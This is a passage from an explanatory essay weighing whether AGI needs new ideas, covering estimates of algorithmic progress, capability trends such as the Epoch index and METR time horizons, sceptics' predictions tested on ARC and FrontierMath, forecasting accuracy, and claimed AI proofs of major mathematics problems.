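The two figures also use different baselines. The figure of 352 comes from comparing the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. The figure of 7.2 comes from comparing 103 transformers with 127 other networks, after allowing for general progress from year to year. Compute also rose from year to year, so if the transformer's advantage grew with compute, the formula would probably have counted much of that growth as general progress. A growing advantage would also explain why progress didn't slow after the transformer appeared, since developers were still gaining more from it as their models grew.

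The 352 figure also has a serious weakness, because the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 estimate is for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22, about 100,000 times as many. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by a quarter in either direction, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860, and a less favourable version of this check gives 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the corrected balance still account for most of the gain in every case, but the 72% is much less certain than it looks.

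Small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced the faulty 2020 advice about the balance, since corrected, partly to experiments on models that were too small. LSTMs might also do better at large scale than the fitted curve implies, because nobody has spent years learning how to enlarge them. In these experiments, removing one standard LSTM setting cut the prediction error from 6.5 to 5.9.

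The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least over the range tested. A share of 20% therefore looks too low, but the true share could be well above or below 72%.

### Better data instead of better ideas

Neither study ran experiments on the quality of training text. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, now thinks data may account for much of the gain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. He thinks it plausible that efficiency improved tenfold a year, which would mean a gain of about a million-fold between the two models, yet their designs are not very different. He suggests that developers gained a great deal by filtering web text and by training smaller models on the output of larger ones (distillation).

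*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, compared the gains from newer training text with those from newer training recipes. The researchers took one openly published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

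Using both the newest text and the newest recipe multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or by about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. Separate gains seem to overlap when developers combine them, as with the components of the transformer.

This fits the steady-progress view better than the transformer result does. The better text came from many rounds of collecting, filtering and testing rather than from a single discovery, and anyone with enough money and patience could continue that work. But most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can get only so much out of a fixed supply. Benson-Tilsen made a similar argument when he compared human text to a dam that developers could open only once.

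The experiment also starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it leaves out the change that dominates the other study's total. Its largest models used 10^19 operations, and careful selection of training text may matter less for bigger models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. The researchers caution against dismissing the work on recipes. They argue that its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible by preventing failures that occur only at that size. A compute-equivalent gain measured on small models doesn't include this benefit.

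### How fast the methods are improving

Researchers also disagree about the overall rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores from many tests, instead of text prediction alone, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Its estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on the family of models used to judge the value of extra compute.

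MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models released from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. It found that the requirement fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on the averaging method. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one whose training compute isn't counted.

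| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (revised) | Reconstructed gain, 2012–2023 | About 2.1 | None given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5 to 64, as later recalculated |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many tests | About 6 | 1 to 50 |
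| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, including later training | About 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | One researcher's expectation for catching up over the next year | About 20 | 2 to 200 |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The lowest figure covers public recipes at small scale, and the highest covers imitation as well as invention. Figures that agree can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year measure three different things, one of which is the cost of running a finished model rather than training it.

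The 2024 formula assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given time, which Ho calls "clearly false" in the newsletter. He reports an argument by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess has still risen to about tenfold a year, because several methods point to rapid progress.

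The source of progress matters more to the dispute about AGI than its rate. A threefold yearly gain that depends on larger training runs will fade if developers can no longer afford to enlarge them. Epoch AI found that models had recently kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute, which is one reason to doubt that everything depends on larger runs.

### The overall trend

Most single tests are useful for only a year or two, because the first models score near zero and later ones near 100%. To follow progress for longer, the research group combined nearly 40 of them into one scale, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Ho and colleagues explain the method in their 2025 paper. Each model has an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and the formula for a model's expected score is:

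score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. The slope *α* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. With a slope of 2, for example, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best match the known scores, in this case 1,324 results from 179 models. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

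The calculation uses no dates, but the best models' estimated ability rose at a fairly steady rate that sped up once. In the 2025 paper, it rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. On the published index, which uses a different scale, the rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

The other widely cited trend is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to the website Globaia, that length rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is almost 15 doublings in about seven years, or one every six months on average. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of the trend rose by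 about 40% in October 2024.

These two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues' ability scores explained 85% of the variation in time horizons. In late 2025, they extended the trend in a straight line and projected a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks.

METR can no longer test that forecast well, because it regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. It therefore can't say whether the newest models are on, above or below the old trend. Other evidence depends more on opinion. Globaia cites a November 2026 assessment in which METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but also admitted that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

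The Epoch index has different weaknesses. Its tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where developers have concentrated their efforts, and a company can train a model to do well on a familiar kind of test without improving it as much at ordinary work. A steady rise in the index is good evidence that models keep improving at what researchers know how to test, but weaker evidence about abilities that pessimists think nobody can yet measure, such as forming original concepts.

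### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

The faster rise since 2024 may be the effect of one idea, reasoning models. That is the explanation given in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 report that examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and METR's time horizons. For those three, two straight lines with a break between them predicted new results better than the alternatives, which included a single line and a curve that keeps getting steeper.

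The dates fit only loosely. The index began to rise faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. The 2025 scores had already risen from 1.67 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The method for finding changes of pace also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of trials on synthetic data that had none, though the agreement with METR's separate measurements makes a false alarm less likely here.

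Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm depends on which of the earlier meanings of "something new" one uses. Ho and colleagues call them a "paradigm shift", and the models did change where improvement came from. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved results on math and science tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That is more than the 7.2-fold gain the 2024 study estimated for the transformer, but the comparison favors reasoning models because it leaves out the much greater compute they use to answer each question.

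The underlying technology changed very little. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the gains came from further training. If so, reasoning was a new way to train an existing transformer, although Alexander counts it as a separate fork.

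Its effect on the trend was modest for something with that name. AI Impacts' formula for the size of a jump can be applied to the 2025 scores. The best score in that paper's list of well-known models was 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, reached 2.16 in September. At the earlier pace of 0.352 a year, the jump was:

(2.16 − 1.81) ÷ 0.352 − 0.25 = 0.74 years

Reasoning training therefore put the field about nine months ahead of its old trend, whereas AI Impacts counted a jump as large only if it put a field a century ahead. Ho and colleagues also found that someone who extended the trend in early September 2024, without knowing that reasoning models were coming, would have made a forecast for the following year that was only slightly too low.

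Optimists can take this as a clear success for their approach, because the next idea came roughly when it was needed to continue the trend, and forecasters didn't have to know what it was. Pessimists can accept all of that, because reasoning training works on problems whose answers can be checked, and they expect present methods to keep improving on those problems.

### What a smooth curve can hide

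A few large ideas can produce the same steady trend that people often take as evidence of many small steps. If efficiency triples every year, the cause could be twelve improvements a year of about 10% each, or one idea every three years that multiplies efficiency by 27. If developers need three years to refine each large idea and build it into bigger models, the two histories will look almost identical on a graph.

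Growing compute makes the curve smoother still, because one invention can keep producing measured progress for years after anyone last improved it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same improved design but are trained with more compute each year. In the first version of their paper, the advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which shows no progress. Someone who compared them only with the LSTM would see rapid, regular improvement in methods even though nobody had found a new one.

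A smooth curve suggests that the gaps between large ideas have not yet been long enough to interrupt progress. In the history of the transformer, growing compute kept progress going between ideas, so steady progress could end if spending levels off before the next idea arrives. With reasoning models, the next idea came while the old ones were still producing gains.

Another problem with the compute-equivalent gain is that it can compare two methods only at a level of performance both can reach. If an old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's level, no amount of compute will make up the difference, and the gain is infinite or undefined. An idea that removed the kind of limit pessimists expect would have no finite value on this scale, so decades of measured gains could not have included one.

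## Barriers that were predicted, and what happened to them

Sceptics have named many obstacles that they thought existing AI methods could not overcome, and some of these claims are now old enough to check. How an obstacle was overcome matters as much as whether it was. If larger models were enough, the sceptic was wrong about the limits of existing methods. If developers needed a new technique, the sceptic was right that something was missing, though the technique may have been an ordinary advance of the kind optimists expect.

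### Simple mistakes by early language models

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, when one trophy was added to two, it gave the total as five. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described similar mistakes by GPT-3, its much larger successor. In one, GPT-3 continued a story about a thirsty person drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it by having the person die. Marcus and Davis thought these systems had no model of how the world works, and that training them on more text would not give them one.

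In June 2022, Alexander put some of the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* reports that it correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them, and scored 4.5 out of six on the questions the earlier GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions with different details, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples. Alexander argued that the failures Marcus found tended to last only a year or two. He admitted that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a chatbot can stop making its silliest mistakes even if real intelligence still requires a scientific revolution.

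Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, answered that developers had fixed particular examples while the general weakness remained. Davis found that the test was flawed because Alexander had asked only questions the older model had failed. Language models answer partly at random. If a model gets every question right half the time, retesting it on its failures will produce a score of 50% even though the model hasn't changed. The retest will also miss any questions that the older model got right and a newer model gets wrong. Davis tried the full set of roughly 150 questions and found a much smaller improvement, with some backsliding.

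Alexander attributed the improvement to model size, but his comparison doesn't isolate size because the newer version, which Marcus identifies as InstructGPT, was also trained on human ratings by OpenAI.

Alexander and Marcus gave probabilities that were closer than their arguments suggest. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first AGI would involve no further paradigm shift, so he thought a shift was more likely than not. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs one. They differed more about symbolic methods. Marcus thought it 80% likely that AGI would need them, and took Alexander's figure to be 34%.

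Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10", identical to GPT-3 except for its size, could follow novels and films well enough to explain the characters' motives and say when to laugh. Nobody has run that test, because developers changed the training method as well as the size. They added training on human ratings and on checkable problems, so today's models can't show whether size alone would have met his condition.

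A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who appears to be Marcus later restated his main claim from 2022 that more training data alone would not fix false statements and poor reasoning. That claim has held up better than his examples, since reasoning improved most after developers changed how they trained models. But careful optimists also accept the claim, so its being right doesn't show that AGI needs new science.

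In the same debate, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that GPT-3 was not set up to take in or express intentions, which was why nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use language models for both, and no developer first had to work out how to represent intentions. Pinker may still be right that the models lack intentions, but if so, this has not prevented either use.

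### A bet about pictures

Alexander also made a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor in June 2022. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the parts of a scene but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that solving this would require a real model of the world and might be as hard as building AGI. Alexander bet that by June 2025 an image model would get at least three of five described scenes completely right, with ten attempts at each. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the results:

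| Date | Model | Scenes right, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's own marking |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 |

Vitor overestimated how hard the problem was, since GPT-4o drew all five scenes and was not AGI. Size alone probably doesn't explain the success, because GPT-4o also used a new technique within deep learning. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 turned random noise into a picture step by step, while GPT-4o produces pictures piece by piece, much as it produces text.

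Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered the skill. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He pointed out that the five original scenes had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Alexander had also found a long request that GPT-4o got wrong, though he compared this to a person trying to remember complicated instructions after hearing them once. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

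### Chollet's ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of tests around what he thought language models lacked. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his complaint that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years by drawing the industry into language models. Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts help little. Chollet thought progress would come from programs that search for such rules.

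For several years the scores supported his view. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said that language models had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, but not on the puzzles used for scoring. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step change and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which is closer to what he had recommended than to the models he had criticised.

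This is the best example of an obstacle that a new technique overcame after scaling had failed. Chollet was right that larger models of the same kind would make little progress. But the company he had accused of holding the field back solved the problem with a new way to train the networks he had considered a dead end.

His next test, ARC-AGI-2, used harder puzzles of the same kind. Two to ten members of the public tried each one, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set. In December 2025, the best entry in a public competition scored 24% and the best commercial model 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

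ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* describes Chollet's aim of measuring whether AI systems can learn by themselves in unfamiliar situations. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error scores badly.

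When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored about 0.5%. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long histories. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, possibly with the second harness.

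ARC Prize's researchers had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need to explore far more than a person does. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles, so this is a fair comparison with ordinary people, but experts would be harder to beat.

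In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra's performance meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Astra invented a compact, code-like notation to record where objects were and how they interacted. When another harness let it run programs, it wrote maze solvers and search algorithms for particular games. This gives some support to Marcus, who had said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one part of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. But Alexander had predicted only that people would not need to add symbolic systems deliberately, which is consistent with Astra making its own.

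### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, a figure that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* also reports.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, fixing errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Those errors explain little of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole tier would have meant solving only about 9% of the sound problems.

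FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, so they suit the kind of training that produced reasoning models. A high score is good evidence that this training works on very hard mathematics, but weaker evidence about the ability Benson-Tilsen considers missing, because somebody else has already chosen the question and the concepts needed to state it.

### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

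Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two problems, so they missed by three, which is less dramatic than saying that a model reached the 2030 forecast almost at once. But the institute had also found in an earlier study that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three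 other tests, so the pattern doesn't depend on those 15 problems.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Alexander's pictures, overestimating progress. He had declared victory after three months, but professional evaluators gave him only one scene out of five. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of success in 2023 at 90%, and prediction market users put it at 62%. The evaluators then awarded two scenes, one short of the target.

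Self-driving cars are the best-known case of excessive optimism. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It did not, though Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. In November 2026, LeCun pointed out that "level 5" driving, the ability to drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could, still did not exist. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes his post and a reply that self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers and driving better than people. Both claims can be true, since a car can drive very well in the cities its makers have prepared it for without reaching level 5.

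These cases suggest a pattern, though there are too few to establish it. Progress beat the forecasts in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily mark millions of attempts. It fell behind them on pictures that people had to judge and in driving, where mistakes are dangerous and practice is slow. Benson-Tilsen expected systems to be lopsided in this way. If he is right, forecasters surprised by fast progress on checkable tests should not shorten their estimates for everything else by the same amount.

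### Obstacles that sceptics say remain

Byrnes and Toner both said that language models lack continual learning. Recent results show that models can learn more during a task than early scores suggested, if they can keep what they have worked out.

OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The record showed the model's earlier moves but not the reasons for them, so the model had to work the game out again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would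 have scored 48%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. It scored at least 96.7% at every setting with the harness that preserved its reasoning.

A model can also use notes written by another model. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports that a small Google model scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with notes from a stronger model. Agno, which sells software for building AI agents, ran the experiment itself. The small model may also have been following something like a walkthrough, which would show that it could use instructions but not that it had gained a skill it could apply elsewhere.

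None of this changes the network itself, so a model loses what it has learned if it loses its notes. Demski seems to be right that longer memory can make up for much of the missing ability over the length of a game. But a good score on a short game doesn't show that a model could keep learning for months, which Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen doubt.

The evidence on learning from little data differs for a model's training and for what it learns afterwards. LeCun complained that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car makers have billions of hours of recordings. One reader replied that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. Astra's results show that a trained model can now learn some unfamiliar games from less experience than a person needs. They don't measure how much data training takes, so they don't test Benson-Tilsen's prediction on that point.

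Other methods can work with very little data, but they perform much worse. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's own puzzles. This self-published result suggests that symbolic methods can still help when computing power is limited. It doesn't show that the largest models need them, since those models score over 90% on the test.

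Marcus's complaint about reliability also still holds. On a test of factual recall that penalises false answers, the best model in November 2026 scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Models have improved, but users still have to check the answers.

### Whether sceptics move the goal

Optimists' frequent complaint that sceptics choose a harder test when AI passes one is mostly unfair to Chollet. Before scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped, Lukas Donkers, one of the test's developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score would not mean AGI, but that people could be very confident AGI had not arrived as long as the test stood unsolved. On this account, passing the test removes one reason to believe AGI is absent, and ARC Prize's response to Astra was consistent with that.

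Marcus's claims are harder to judge. He and Davis have named the same broad weaknesses since 2019, including physical reasoning, causal reasoning and keeping track of objects, but their examples have become harder. An early one involved adding one trophy to two, while a later one involved drawing a three-headed bear beside a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. There is no agreed standard for passing "physical reasoning", so any remaining mistake can count as proof that a model lacks it, even though people make mistakes too. Alexander gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether Marcus would say that she had no model of the world. Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 is more useful than his list of weaknesses because it has a date, though people will still have to agree on what makes a failure "easy to find".

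Optimists can also change what counts as AGI. After Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Sceptics, in turn, complain that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to reveal. The classic example is chess. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer writing poetry. He assumed that chess required general intelligence because people use theirs to play it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

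The ARC tests allow a more direct check. If they all measure a general ability to handle new problems, a model that does well on the first two should do reasonably well on the third. ARC Prize's scores from October and November 2026 show that this is often not so:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
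| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small solves about 80% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which Chollet's team designed to require adapting to something new, yet it can hardly play the games. Some of the gap may come from differences in harness, and the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles do not. Even so, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee a broader ability to adapt to new things.

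The three leading models pass all three tests, which could mean that they have general ability or that the largest companies had time to prepare for each kind of problem. On both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, scores began near zero, and the best models later came close to 100%. The next test may help to distinguish these explanations if models take it before anyone can train for it, because high scores on the first day would be much better evidence of general ability. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI systems that improve themselves.

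## What AI systems' own research shows

AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved, so both camps can compare what the systems produce with what pessimists said they lacked. Research includes several kinds of work, and an AI system might be good at some and poor at others:

- solving a problem that somebody else has stated;
- improving a method when a measurement shows which version is better;
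- choosing a question worth answering;
- creating a concept that changes how a field thinks.

If optimists are right that ordinary techniques will lead to AGI, AI systems that can do the first two could already help a lot. Benson-Tilsen and Deutsch care most about the last. The evidence is strongest for solving stated problems, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics.

### From a false claim to hundreds of proofs

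In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had missed. Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did disprove an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians were also using AI much more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution.

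Epoch AI then tried to measure how often AI can solve such problems. Bloom chose 68 problems he considered important and difficult from the 652 still open on his site. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in a form a computer could check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

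That result soon seemed to understate what AI could do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, within about two months, although the problems were chosen for their difficulty. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. The comparison is uneven, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and did not have to supply a computer-checked proof within $300.

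That release, which OpenAI published on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

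OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 published results imply a success rate of about 9%, or 6% counting only the claimed full solutions. The true rate might be higher, because the company published only results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. A list of them would help settle the dispute about AGI, because a pattern in the failures might show what kind of idea the model can't find.

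### The most famous problems

At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a second in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's proof concludes that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, after a smaller group had spent 50 hours on a related one.

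In late October, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another prize problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a consistent mathematical basis. The other half, called the mass gap, remains open. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly prime numbers are spread.

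These claims came far sooner than most forecasters expected. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance of such a result by 2040. If either the Navier–Stokes or the Riemann proof is correct, it came in 2026.

### What people have checked

Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to check that this statement matches the famous problem and that the code makes no extra assumptions.

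Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 problems with such code in the October release, about a third, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%. They add that nobody had yet confirmed that the code's statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal for advanced mathematics. Still, the papers without code deserve less confidence until specialists have read them.

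Mathematicians also learned that correct code doesn't guarantee a correct paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the paper may not explain the argument that the computer checked.

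A committee of five physicists examined the roughly one million lines of Yang–Mills code and declared on 10 November that it proved the right statement. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI had still not published, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI convened the panel, so the committee's approval is less independent than a journal's would be.

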